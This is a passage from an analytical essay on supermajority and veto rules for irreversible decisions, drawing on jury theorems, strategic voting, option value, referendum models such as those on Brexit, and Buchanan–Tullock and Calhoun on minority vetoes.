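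Sources can also share a fault. If the inspectors all rely on one safety test, and that test has a 1% chance of being wrong, their agreement can't raise the odds above 99 to 1, however many there are. If approval requires odds of 1,000 to 1, the chance of a shared error would have to be below about one in 1,000.

But shared sources also weaken the case against percentages. Suppose there are still nine teams, each now right 75% of the time, and each team persuades one-ninth of the delegates. Approval at 1,000 to 1 requires a margin of seven among the teams, so eight of the nine must be in favour. That requires eight-ninths of the delegates, whether there are 90 or 9,000. The required share does not fall as the assembly grows, because the extra delegates bring no extra evidence. List's *What is special about the proportion?* reaches a related result by dropping a different assumption. The proportion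 can matter if voters' reliability depends on the size of the group. For example, members of a very large body might study the question less carefully because each has so little influence.

Pasquino quotes Condorcet's warning that large assemblies can't consist of very enlightened people, and that on many questions their members will combine ignorance with prejudice. If that makes them wrong more often than right, a supermajority rule would block more proposals, but it would block good ones more often than bad ones.

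### Infinite losses and unknown odds

Some writers on human extinction hold that no finite number could express how bad it would be. If R is infinite, the required margin is infinite too, and an assembly should refuse even if every member votes in favour. It should also refuse if the chance of extinction is one in a trillion, since any fraction of an infinite loss is infinite. This rule would forbid almost everything, because hardly any act has exactly zero probability of contributing to a catastrophe.

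Treating extinction as an infinite loss would, like the strong precautionary principle, forbid refusing a new laboratory as well as approving it, because there is a very small chance that humanity would die out for lack of a drug the laboratory could have produced. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, so comparing them gives no answer. An assembly could instead choose the option with the lower probability of extinction. That is sensible, but the assembly would still have to decide which option is more dangerous, and votes and evidence matter again for that decision.

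Treating the loss as enormous but finite gives more moderate results. If a wrong approval is a trillion times as bad as a wrong refusal, independent voters who are each right 60% of the time need a margin of 69 votes to approve, or 535 out of 1,001. The required margin is not very sensitive to the size of R, but it depends heavily on whether the voters are independent. If they all draw on the same nine independent sources, each right 60% of the time, they could never be sure enough to approve.

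Often nobody knows the starting odds either. In the example with 1,000-to-1 harms, an assembly that starts with even odds needs a margin of 18, and one that starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against safety needs 35. If an assembly's members can't say which starting odds are more accurate, they don't know what margin to require.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a way to make such decisions without probabilities. He defended maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, but only under conditions taken largely from Rawls. The decision-makers must lack reliable information about the probabilities and care relatively little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees. The other options must have possible outcomes that they could not accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, not merely imaginable.

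These conditions exclude most everyday risks. Crossing a road could kill you, but you know roughly how likely that is. The third smallpox laboratory comes closer to meeting them. An epidemic would be unacceptable, and two laboratories already do the research, so a third might add little. The threat is also realistic, because a medical photographer in Birmingham died of smallpox in 1978 after the virus escaped from a university laboratory. But records of such accidents provide some evidence of how often they happen, so the probabilities are not completely unknown. And if a serious pandemic were likely to come from a related virus, people could no longer say that they cared little about the research.

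Where the conditions do hold, maximin supports something closer to a ban than to a supermajority, because its recommendation doesn't depend on how many people think the laboratory is safe. Gardiner's principle gives voters a better question to answer, but they may disagree about whether the conditions hold, so they still need a voting rule. If one member's assertion were enough to establish that a threat was realistic, every member would have a veto, while requiring a majority to establish it would put the majority back in control.

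### When jurors allow for one another's votes

The calculations so far assume that people vote as their evidence suggests. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that a high threshold can give voters a reason not to. Their paper *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) argues that a unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common.

Suppose a jury of twelve must be unanimous to convict. Each juror has one private clue, which is right 70% of the time, and considers wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal equally bad. One juror's clue points to innocence. If any other juror votes to acquit, the defendant goes free whatever she does, so her vote matters only if the other eleven all vote to convict. If they vote according to their clues, there are eleven clues of guilt against her one of innocence, which puts the odds of guilt at nearly 4,800 to 1. A juror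 who reasons this way will vote to convict despite her own clue.

But the other jurors can reason in the same way. If they all voted to convict regardless of their clues, she could learn nothing from their eleven votes and would do better to follow her own clue. In equilibrium, where no juror could do better by changing how she votes, jurors whose clue points to innocence vote to convict about 82% of the time.

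| Jury of twelve, clues right 70% of the time | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Seven votes convict, jurors follow their clues | 4% | 12% |
| Unanimity, jurors follow their clues | Fewer than one in a million | 99% |
| Unanimity, jurors vote strategically | 21% | 48% |

Unanimity would protect the innocent almost perfectly if jurors voted according to their own clues, though it would free nearly all the guilty. When jurors vote strategically, unanimity convicts five times as many innocent people as a rule of seven votes. According to *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, which calls the result the "Jury Paradox", the chance that strategic jurors convict an innocent defendant under unanimity never falls to zero, however large the jury.

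The comparison changes if the jurors themselves consider one error far worse. Suppose they accept Blackstone's ratio, so that each will convict only if the odds of guilt are at least ten to one. Strategic jurors then convict about 0.4% of innocent defendants under unanimity, against about 0.9% if eight votes are enough. So unanimity does protect the innocent in a jury of this size, but it also acquits far more guilty defendants, 87% instead of 28%. The eight-vote rule also gives these jurors no reason to vote against their clues.

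Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested in a laboratory whether people vote as the theory predicts. They gave each participant a private clue about which of two states was true, one representing guilt and the other innocence. They varied the size of the group (three or six), the votes needed to convict (a majority or all), and whether members could deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of those whose clue pointed to innocence voted to convict. When clues are right 70% of the time, the theory predicts that 31% of such people will do so in groups of three and 65% in groups of six.

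The group decisions fitted the theory less well. The experimenters found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. With 70% clues, the theory predicts this for groups of three, with 14% of innocent defendants convicted under unanimity and 22% under majority rule. For groups of six it predicts the reverse, with 19% convicted under unanimity and 7% under majority rule. One likely reason for the mismatch is that people don't calculate perfectly. Under unanimity, one vote to acquit prevents a conviction, whether it is cast from principle or by mistake, so a little unpredictability in how people vote makes wrongful convictions less likely.

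Real juries also differ from the model in ways that favour unanimity. In the model, one vote to acquit sets the defendant free. In many real trials, a jury that can't agree produces a mistrial, and the prosecution may try again. Jurors can also tell each other what they know before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997) adds each of these features to the model and identifies general conditions in which jurors do best by voting sincerely. When they vote sincerely, unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

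The possibility of a mistrial changes a juror's reasoning because her vote can then decide the outcome both when everyone else wants to convict and when everyone else wants to acquit. She no longer has reason to assume that the others all have evidence of guilt. Many votes on irreversible proposals resemble this kind of trial, since an assembly that fails to approve a laboratory this year can usually vote again. But repeated votes give supporters several chances, so a dangerous proposal may eventually pass if members change their minds partly at random.

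The experimental evidence is a weak basis for a rule about catastrophe, because the groups had at most six members and their decisions could not kill anyone. But the experiments do suggest that people sometimes vote against their own evidence when the rule requires unanimity, so a unanimous vote may contain less information than it appears to. An assembly could reduce this problem by asking each member to record her evidence before learning how the others will vote.

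### Death sentences by eight votes or ten

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that the strongest argument for abolishing the death penalty was the impossibility of correcting judicial errors. But he also thought that courts could not wait for mathematical certainty, because unpunished crime is dangerous too. He therefore asked whether the proof was strong enough for citizens to fear a wrongful conviction less than the crimes that might follow an acquittal.

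Most American states with the death penalty require a unanimous jury before a court can impose it. Alabama requires ten of twelve votes. Florida used to allow a bare majority of jurors to recommend death, raised the requirement to ten votes in 2016 and to all twelve in 2017, and then lowered it to eight in 2023. The legislature lowered it after a jury voted nine to three to execute the man who murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland. Because the vote was not unanimous, he received a life sentence. Both states still require a unanimous jury to convict a defendant of the murder.

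Florida also has the most known exonerations of people sentenced to death. The Death Penalty Information Center, a research organisation in Washington, had counted 30 by 2024. In most of the cases where the jury's vote on the sentence is known, at least one juror had voted against death. Opponents of the 2023 law see this as evidence that a divided jury is a warning sign of a wrongful conviction.

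It is plausible that death sentences from divided juries are more often mistaken, because a juror with a lingering doubt about guilt may agree to convict and then refuse to vote for execution. But the count of exonerations can't establish this. Florida allowed divided recommendations for decades, so many of its death sentences came from divided juries. If 80% of all death sentences did, we would expect about 80% of the exonerated to have had divided juries even if those juries were no more likely to be wrong. To test the claim, we would have to compare the share of mistaken sentences after divided votes with the share after unanimous ones. That requires the jury's vote in every case, including those where nobody found an error. Exonerations also miss innocent people whom lawyers stopped trying to clear after their execution.

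The exonerations cast more doubt on whether unanimity will prevent irreversible mistakes. A sentencing jury votes on what punishment the defendant deserves, but the error in these cases was usually about whether he had committed the crime, and the trial juries had been unanimous on that question. When twelve jurors hear the same mistaken witness, their agreement is closer to one independent judgment than to twelve. If the state imprisons such a defendant instead of executing him, it can still release him when the mistake is discovered.

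## The case for a higher threshold when a decision cannot be undone

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open, as a prison sentence does and an execution does not. The case for a wide margin of votes depended on one error being much worse than the other, but option value can justify waiting even when both errors are equally bad, because people may learn more later.

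### The price of keeping a choice open

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied irreversible choices using the case of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the same idea for the conservation of natural areas.

Suppose a town can build a road through a forest now or decide in ten years. Once felled, the forest cannot be restored. The road would be worth £6m a decade. The forest is worth £4m in the first decade and has an equal chance of being worth £12m or nothing in the second, depending on what botanists have found there by then.

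| Plan | First decade | Second decade if the forest proves valuable | Second decade if it does not | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | £6m | £6m | £6m | £12m |
| Never build | £4m | £12m | £0 | £10m |
| Wait, then decide | £4m | £12m | £6m | £13m |

The town does better to wait, but a planner who replaced the forest's uncertain future value with its average, £6m, would build now, because £12m is more than £10m. Henry proved that using averages this way leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for people who don't dislike risk.

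If the botanists learned nothing, waiting would be worth only £10m. Economists call the extra £3m quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying. Waiting is worthwhile here because it costs the town £2m in lost benefits from the road in the first decade. If it cost more than £3m, the town should build at once.

The OECD notes that quasi-option value exists only when a decision combines uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the town already knew that the forest would be worth £6m in the second decade, it should build now. It should also build now if it could cheaply restore the forest later, since it could then collect £6m from the road in the first decade and still choose the better use in the second. Waiting would also achieve nothing if the botanists could learn the forest's value only by felling it.

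The result is less general when a town can fell part of a forest. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions then need changing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, but that the effect fails if people are very unwilling to give up consumption in one period for more in another.

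In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein proposed the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, which applies this theory to regulators who don't know how large or likely a harm is. He later described what regulators give up to keep the choice open as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information comes in. He also found an implicit form of the idea in the US National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to report any irreversible commitment of resources that a project would involve.

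In the forest example, the premium is £2m and the option is worth £3m. The principle therefore supports delay only up to a price, which someone has to estimate. It also gives no clear answer when waiting does irreversible harm too. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) makes the more general argument that precaution can rule out every available course.

### When voters hold the option

Having an option can make a voter worse off, because other people may use it against her, whereas a single decision-maker can ignore any option she doesn't want. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) works out what this means for the choice of threshold.

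In the model, a group votes on a project that could run for two periods, say years. Each year some voters gain from it and the others lose. A voter knows which side she is on this year, but has an even chance of being on either side next year. If the project passes now, it runs for both years and nobody can stop it. If it fails, the group votes again next year under the same rule, once each voter knows her new side.

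A higher threshold can make a good project pass sooner. Suppose a project brings each gainer £80 a year and costs each loser £20. A voter who loses this year expects to gain £30 next year, the average of an £80 gain and a £20 loss, so passing the project now is worth £10 to her over the two years. Under simple majority in a large electorate, a rejected project has about an even chance of passing next year, so waiting is worth £15 to her and she votes "no". Under a two-thirds rule, a rejected project has almost no chance next year, because about half of the voters will be losers again. Waiting is then worth almost nothing to her, so she votes "yes". This year's gainers also vote "yes", and the project passes unanimously.

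With a bad project, the amounts are reversed, so gainers receive £20 and losers pay £80. A voter who gains this year expects to lose £30 next year, so passing the project now would cost her £10 overall. But under simple majority, waiting would cost her £15 on average, because the others may adopt the project next year anyway. She therefore votes for a project that she expects to lose money on, because she at least gets this year's £20. Under a two-thirds rule, the project is unlikely to pass next year, so she can safely vote "no".

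Messner and Polborn then asked which threshold is best for a group that doesn't know what projects it will face. They assumed that every project has the same £100 gap between gainers and losers, and that the loser's cost is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £100. The best threshold is then between 7/11, or about 63.6%, and two-thirds. (The number of votes has to be whole, so the exact share can differ slightly in a small group.)

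This result depends on the chance that a project will pass whatever a particular voter does, which exposes her to harmful projects, and the chance that her vote will decide the matter, which can only help her. Raising the threshold lowers both chances, but the first falls proportionally faster. The added protection is worth more than the lost influence when the threshold is below 7/11, and less when it is above two-thirds. For a very large electorate, the formula shows that the two balance at a threshold of 21/32, or about 65.6%.

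The next table applies the model to an assembly of 101 and gives each voter's average gain over the two years, across good and bad projects.

| Rule | Average gain per voter |
|---|---|
| One final vote by simple majority | £19.74 |
| Second vote possible, simple majority both times | £12.75 |
| Second vote possible, two-thirds both times | £18.75 |
| Second vote possible, simple majority first and unanimity second | £19.74 |

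When the group can vote again, simple majority is the worst of the rules that Messner and Polborn compare. Even unanimity does better. A threshold only slightly above a half is not much of an improvement. Requiring 52 of the 101 votes gives each voter about £14.04, and requiring 56 gives about £17.50. The model therefore gives a strong reason to avoid low thresholds, but in an assembly of this size it hardly matters which threshold the group chooses between two-thirds and unanimity.

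The group would do better still if it could vote only once. Nobody would then be thinking about next year, so losers would accept good projects and gainers would reject bad ones. The two-thirds rule has the same effect on voters, but it also blocks most of the projects in between, which a simple majority would have passed and which are worth a little on average. Messner and Polborn prove that for any group of more than five voters, the option to wait leaves people worse off on average, even with the best single threshold.

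That harm disappears if the first vote needs only a simple majority and any later vote needs a much larger one. But this rule makes an irreversible step easiest to take at the first vote, when voters know least, and few supporters of supermajorities would want that. Messner and Polborn also doubt that the rule would often work, because supporters of a rejected project could present it as a new one.

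Their result depends less on irreversibility than one might expect. When they examined projects that the group might be able to end in the second year by the same supermajority, the best threshold rose instead of falling towards a half, though it stayed below three-quarters. A high threshold for both starting and stopping makes each voter consider whether she wants the project for both years or not at all, which leads to better choices. Their model is therefore mainly an argument about voters who don't know which side they will be on later, and irreversibility is only one reason why this uncertainty matters.

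They think the model suits a country deciding whether to adopt the euro, where people cannot easily predict how the change will affect them. It doesn't suit a vote on job quotas for women or an ethnic minority, where most people know which side they will be on next year. If voters are certain to stay on the same side, simple majority is best again.

### One option that lasts and one that does not

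*Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) models a large electorate that can vote repeatedly. LEAVE is permanent, while REMAIN lasts only until the next vote. In each period, remaining is worth half a point to everyone, and leaving is worth one point to those who currently gain from it and nothing to those who currently lose. The share of gainers, p, changes between periods. People value a point next period at δ points now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

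If the group could rejoin at will, it should leave whenever more than half of its members gain. When leaving is permanent, remaining has an option value, Δ*, and the group should leave only if the share of gainers reaches

p* = 1/2 + Δ*, where Δ* = δE[max(0, Δ* + 1/2 − p)].

Here E is the average over all possible shares. The equation compares remaining for now with having already left. If the group leaves at the next vote, the two paths are the same from then on, which gives the zero. If it remains again, it gains 1/2 − p in that period and keeps the option to leave later. The group takes whichever is better, and δ reduces the result because it comes one period later.

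If every share of gainers from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the solution is p* = (1 − √(1−δ))/δ. The third column of the table gives the solution when the share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60% instead.

| Weight on the next period (δ) | Best threshold, gainers vary from 0 to 100% | Best threshold, gainers vary from 40 to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 76% | 55% |
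| 0.99 | 91% | 58% |

The range matters as much as δ. If conditions barely change, the group has little to learn by waiting, and the best threshold stays close to a half. The time between votes matters too, because δ is the discount factor for that whole interval. With a discount of 3% a year, δ is 0.97 for annual votes but only about 0.54 for votes every twenty years. In the middle column's case, the best threshold would be 85% for annual votes and 60% for votes twenty years apart. The longer interval fits the model better, because the model assumes that the share of gainers is independent from one vote to the next, and opinion on a large question carries over from year to year.

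Sometimes the group should never leave, even if everyone would gain from leaving today. Suppose that only 40% gain in an average period. If the group leaves, the average person then loses a tenth of a point in every later period. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, those losses are worth 0.9 points today, while leaving can bring an average gain of at most half a point today. In general, if the average share of gainers p̄ is below a half, the group should never leave when δ is greater than 1/(2(1 − p̄)), which is about 0.83 when p̄ is 40%.

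### How voters can leave when nobody wants to

A simple majority may still vote to leave in such a case. In one of Moldovanu and Rosar's example distributions, 43% of voters gain in an average period, and those who gain are a majority about 40% of the time. If δ is 0.99, everyone, including people who gain today, would prefer a guarantee that the group will never leave.

But suppose a gainer expects the others to vote according to how leaving affects them now. Under simple majority, the group will then probably leave within a few periods whatever she does. Remaining a little longer is worth only 0.38 points to her, while leaving gives her half a point at once, so she votes LEAVE. If all the gainers reason this way, their expectations prove correct and the group leaves early, losing about 6.7 points per person, which is more than a gainer receives from leaving over 13 periods.

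With a threshold above about 60%, the group would remain longer, and the benefit of remaining would exceed half a point. Gainers would then vote REMAIN too, so the group would never leave. If the voters trusted one another to vote REMAIN, a simple majority would give the same result, but a high enough threshold makes that trust unnecessary.

Moldovanu and Rosar conclude that too low a threshold can do much more harm than too high a one. The loss from leaving too early grows without limit as δ approaches 1. If leaving is a good idea in most periods, the loss from too high a threshold is eventually less than one point per person, because some people who lose from leaving today begin to vote for it. They expect to gain later and fear that the chance may not come again soon.

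The conclusion that a high threshold is safe requires the losers to have a lot of foresight and vote against their immediate interests, which they may not do in a real referendum. If they don't, a 90% threshold could keep the group for a very long time in an arrangement that most of its members lose by, and those losses have no limit either.

The model also assumes a polarised electorate. Each voter gains or loses a full half point, so a 51% majority supports leaving as firmly as if everyone would benefit, even though the average gain is tiny. In a version where only 20% of voters have such extreme stakes and most others are close to indifferent, simple majority is the best of the rules considered. When today's gainers are likely to remain gainers, Moldovanu and Rosar find that supermajorities become more useful, whereas Messner and Polborn find that the best threshold falls. The results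 differ because Moldovanu and Rosar let the overall share of gainers vary as much as it does without this persistence. Waiting therefore remains as valuable to the group, but today's gainers have less reason to wait.

### Margins on both sides

Before the Brexit referendum, Nigel Farage, the leader of the UK Independence Party, said that a 52–48 result for REMAIN would be "unfinished business", but that a two-thirds vote would end the matter. Moldovanu and Rosar turn this idea into a voting rule. If the required majority is 60%, the group leaves when LEAVE wins at least 60% of the vote and remains permanently when REMAIN does. Any result in between leads to another vote in the next period.

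This two-sided rule can prevent an early exit that nobody wants. A vote for REMAIN may now help settle the question for good, so a voter no longer has to assume that the group will leave soon anyway. If never leaving is best and people give enough weight to the future, the rule works with any threshold above one half. It also treats the options more equally than an ordinary supermajority rule does. But if leaving is sometimes right, the group still has to choose the correct threshold, the same p* as before.

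Making REMAIN permanent is difficult. A parliament can promise not to hold another referendum, but the next parliament can break that promise. If voters expect that, the rule becomes an ordinary supermajority rule again.

The economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested that Brexit should have required two popular votes at least two years apart, followed by a 60% vote in the House of Commons. In an earlier version of their paper, also called *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2019) study a rule that requires two consecutive majorities. The rule removes the bad outcome without anyone having to calculate an exact threshold, but it can cause a harmful delay when leaving is right. They find that two simple majorities often do better than two supermajorities, because raising the threshold makes such a delay more likely. This supports holding a second vote to confirm the first, like the one the World Health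 Assembly planned for 1999.

Requiring a supermajority for either option can also stop a group from rushing. Chan and Suen (2012), in *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, model a committee that receives new evidence until enough members vote for one of two options. Suppose that three votes out of five are enough, and that one member is so impatient that she will accept either option almost at once. Members who lean towards the first option would like more evidence, but they vote for it now because, if the evidence shifts slightly, the impatient member may help the other side adopt the second option too soon. Members on the other side have the same reason to hurry, so the discussion can end almost immediately.

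If either option needs four votes, one impatient member can no longer force an early decision. Chan and Suen find that supermajority rules instead tend to make groups deliberate for too long, though in one of their examples almost everyone prefers that to deciding too early. Under unanimity, a single very patient member can prolong the discussion indefinitely. Requiring a supermajority for either option favours waiting but is neutral between the options, so it avoids the main objection to an ordinary supermajority. However, the status quo remains in place while the group deliberates.

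### Brexit, Quebec and Montenegro

In June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union, on a turnout of 72%, so about 37% of the electorate voted to leave. In Quebec in 1995, 49.4% voted for independence, and a switch of fewer than 30,000 votes would have reversed the result. Both referendums required only a simple majority. Montenegro's 2006 referendum on independence required 55% of the votes and a turnout above 50%, and independence won with 55.5%.

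We can't use the models to determine whether any of these thresholds was right, because nobody knows how to measure δ or how much the share of gainers would have varied. Someone who wants a particular threshold can probably find plausible assumptions that support it. If the share varies between 40% and 60%, Montenegro's 55% is almost exactly the best threshold for δ = 0.9. Over the same range, the best threshold for δ = 0.5 is 51.7%, and the Brexit vote would narrowly have passed. If the share can vary from 0 to 100%, both the Brexit and the Montenegrin majorities were too small at either value of δ.

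The cases fit the assumption that one option was more permanent than the other. Quebec rejected a similar proposal in 1980, with about 40% in favour, and separatists were able to hold another referendum fifteen years later. A "yes" in 1995 would have been much harder to revisit. Britain can apply to rejoin the EU, but it has no right to the terms it gave up, so whether Brexit is irreversible depends on what terms its voters would accept.

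*The case for supermajority requirements in referendums* (Qvortrup and Trueblood, 2023) defends higher thresholds for binding referendums on constitutional questions, on both legal and democratic grounds. Voters can remove a government at the next election, but they have no fixed date on which to reconsider a referendum. An election can also produce a coalition or a divided legislature, which gives the losers some influence, while the winning side of a referendum gets everything. Qvortrup and Trueblood think it is contradictory to want a referendum to settle a question irreversibly but not require a supermajority.

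Simple majority rule treats voters equally when they can reverse a policy later, but Qvortrup and Trueblood argue that a constitutional change can alter people's standing in the community. In divided societies, they therefore favour requiring a majority in each community or region as well as overall. This part of their argument concerns who might lose from a decision, and it would apply even if nobody learned anything by waiting.

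Montenegro's rule resembles two kinds of threshold that the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends against. The Commission opposes minimum turnouts because they count people who abstain with those who vote "no". It also opposes requiring approval by a minimum share of registered voters, because a proposal could then win most of the votes cast and still fail, which might cause a political crisis. Montenegro would have faced a similar problem if 53% had voted for independence, since its rule required 55%.

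Qvortrup and Trueblood reply that such a crisis is manageable, and less dangerous than an argument after the vote about what counts as a majority. They point to the disputes over Canada's Clarity Act of 2000, which lets the House of Commons decide, after a province votes to secede, whether the majority was "clear". This is a good reason to fix a threshold in advance, but 50% would serve that purpose as well as 60%.

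Supporters of special majorities argue that they seldom block change. Of the 413 referendums that Switzerland held between 1866 and 2015, 228 failed, but only nine of those failed because of the rule that most cantons must also agree. The figures don't include proposals that politicians abandoned because they expected to lose under the rule. They also weaken the case that the rule is useful, because it can have prevented a mistake in at most nine of these votes.

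Turnout requirements can reward opponents of a proposal for staying at home, although Qvortrup and Trueblood consider such requirements always defensible. Suppose 100 people can vote and at least 50 must take part. If 45 vote "yes" and 10 vote "no", the proposal passes. If those 10 stay at home, turnout is 45 and the proposal fails. A 55% threshold among those voting doesn't create this problem, because an extra "no" vote can never help a proposal pass.

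Their idea of irreversibility, that a referendum settles a question for the medium to long term, is also weaker than the one in the economic models. British Columbia's 2005 vote on its electoral system was irreversible in this sense at most, since a later legislature could have restored the old system. Option value gives little support for the 60% requirement there, and people might have learned more about the new system by trying it.

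### When waiting teaches little or closes the choice

If people can learn only by trying a reform, a high threshold may prevent the learning that is supposed to justify it. Moldovanu and Rosar cite a 1991 model by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik in which voters can repeal a reform, but nobody finds out who benefits until it takes effect. A majority may reject a reform that most people would have liked, and keep rejecting it because they learn nothing new. Simple majority rule then already favours the status quo too much, and a supermajority requirement would increase that bias.

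Waiting can resolve only some of the uncertainty about independence or Brexit. A country can watch how others manage outside a union, but it can't learn the terms of its own exit without negotiating them. Waiting can also mean missing out on benefits, as opponents of delaying AI development stress. Nor does a supermajority requirement ensure that anyone uses the extra time to learn. An assembly that postpones a decision for five years without paying for research may face the same uncertainty afterwards.

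The other assumption is that the group can still act later if it does nothing now. Suppose an assembly is voting on whether to move the last few dozen wild animals of a species into captivity. It could release them later, but if it leaves them in the wild, they may die out before the next vote. Moving them is therefore the reversible option, and in Moldovanu and Rosar's model the higher threshold now applies to leaving them where they are. With δ at 0.9 and every share of gainers equally likely, the threshold for moving them falls from 76% to 24%, so about a quarter of the assembly should be able to order the move.

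## The case for a minority veto

An irreversible loss often falls on the same few people, such as the residents of a valley that a dam will flood. Economists calculate option value for a group as a whole, but a gain for the group's average member does not help the people who bear the loss. If they are too few to block a decision under a general two-thirds rule, they may want a veto of their own, so that everyone else has to win their consent.

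### What each extra vote costs and saves

Buchanan and Tullock took unanimity as their ideal, but in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) they explained why people might settle for less. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine someone choosing a voting rule before she knows which side she will be on in later votes. She expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses that other people's decisions will impose on her. These fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because she can then refuse anything that would harm her. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of good agreements that the group never reaches. These rise as more people have to agree, steeply so near unanimity. The best rule is the one that minimizes the sum of external and decision costs.

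Suppose ten farmers share a valley and need a rule for deciding what anyone may build there. If six votes are enough, each farmer has a 40% chance of suffering a harmful decision. Each additional vote required lowers that chance by ten percentage points. The table adds these expected losses to invented decision costs.

| Votes needed out of ten | Decision costs | Total if a harmful decision costs £4,000 | Total if it costs £15,000 | Total if it costs £100,000 |
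|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | £1,000 | **£2,600** | £7,000 | £41,000 |
| 7 | £1,500 | £2,700 | £6,000 | £31,500 |
| 8 | £2,500 | £3,300 | **£5,500** | £22,500 |
| 9 | £4,500 | £4,900 | £6,000 | £14,500 |
| 10 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | **£10,000** |

Six votes are best when the possible loss is £4,000, eight when it is £15,000 and all ten when it is £100,000. Buchanan and Tullock reasoned the same way about decisions that alter people's property or human rights. Someone who fears a very severe loss will put up with a lot of bargaining to keep her right to refuse, and without that right she may prefer that the group make no decisions on the matter. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about simple majority, and thought a 51% threshold hardly better than a 49% one.

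The table assumes that only action does harm. Suppose the farmers must also agree on repairs to a dam, and that failing to agree would cost each of them £100,000. If they have a 20% chance of failing under unanimity and a 5% chance when nine votes are enough, the totals in the last column rise to £30,000 and £19,500. Nine votes are now better than ten, and better than eight even if eight carried no risk of deadlock. A possible catastrophe therefore moves the best rule towards unanimity only if acting would cause it.

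### Paying for consent

A veto can help a group tell good projects from bad ones, because the winners have to compensate the losers. Suppose a project would bring £300 each to 60 villagers and cost the other 40 £200 each. A simple majority could pass it and pay the losers nothing. If the 40 have a veto, the winners can offer each of them a little over £200 and still keep most of their £18,000. But if the project would cost the 40 villagers £500 each, the winners cannot afford to compensate them, and the project fails, as it should. Buchanan and Tullock credit the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell with the related point that some public spending might win nearly everyone's consent if the taxes were shared out differently, even if it could not win a majority under ordinary taxes.

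The difficulty is that people can refuse their consent in order to raise its price. In the first version of the project, the winners gain £10,000 more than the losers lose. If every one of the 40 has to agree, each can demand most of that £10,000, and 40 such demands would sink the project. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, explains why holdouts become so much worse near unanimity. If a rule requires 80% of the owners around a building site to consent, a developer who meets an unreasonable demand can turn to another owner. When the rule requires all of them, there is nobody else to turn to. Some American towns had a rule of the first kind, which let any 20% of nearby owners object to an exception from the zoning plan. (A treaty on AI that needed every state's consent would invite the same bargaining.)

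Irreversible losses make holdouts harder to recognise. A villager who asks for £1m to leave her house may be bluffing, or the house may be worth that much to her. Either way, she has a reason to conceal the lowest price she would accept. And if money cannot make up for the loss, as with a burial ground, even an honest veto-holder would refuse any price.

The theory also depends on the shape of the two cost curves. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, shows that the best rule need not lie between the extremes. Suppose external costs stay high until almost everyone has to agree, as they might when the group could confiscate someone's land. Suppose also that the first few people are the hardest to persuade and the rest tend to follow. A group that requires 80% would then do most of the bargaining that unanimity involves but get little of the protection. It would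 do better to require unanimity or leave the matter to private choice. In another of Nguyen's cases, each extra vote required adds as much to one cost as it takes from the other, so every rule is equally good.

Nguyen's example of a group best served by unanimity, communist parties, is less convincing, because a unanimity rule protects people only if they can safely withhold consent. Communist party members voted almost unanimously because those who voted against the leadership could lose their careers.

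Buchanan and Tullock's argument assumes that people can't tell which side of a vote they will usually be on. They therefore thought it had little relevance to societies sharply divided by class, race or religion, where one group already has the advantage, even though these are the societies where minorities most often ask for a veto.

### Calhoun's concurrent majority

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former vice-president, wrote the classic defence of minority vetoes for a divided society. His *Disquisition on Government*, which appeared after his death in 1850 and is reprinted in *Union and Liberty*, starts from the claim that people feel what affects themselves more strongly than what affects others. He concludes that rulers will abuse their power unless someone can stop them. Elections make rulers answer to the voters, but this only passes control to the majority, which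 is just as tempted to oppress everyone else. Even equal taxes can become a means of oppression, because the government spends more of the money on some people than on others, who then pay more than they receive.

Calhoun distinguished two ways of finding out what a community wants. A numerical majority counts everyone together, while a concurrent majority requires each major interest to agree separately, through its own majority. Each interest would get either a share in making the laws or a veto on carrying them out. Because the party in power does not need written limits on government and will read them loosely, he thought such limits were not enough unless the people they protect could enforce them. In a passage reprinted in *Discourse On The Constitution and Government*, he called this ability the "negative power" and held that there could be no constitution without it.

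Critics objected that so many vetoes would paralyse the government. Calhoun answered that when people must act and can act only together, they compromise. His example was the jury, whose twelve members have to agree and rarely fail to. He thought the pressure to agree would be even greater in a government, because suspending it even briefly would bring anarchy.

Calhoun's reply works only if every party finds deadlock intolerable. Jurors want to go home and have no stake in the verdict. But a group that is content with the status quo can wait indefinitely, so the pressure to compromise falls on those who need a change. His argument is therefore better suited to a budget, without which the government would have to close, than to a proposal to end an existing harm.

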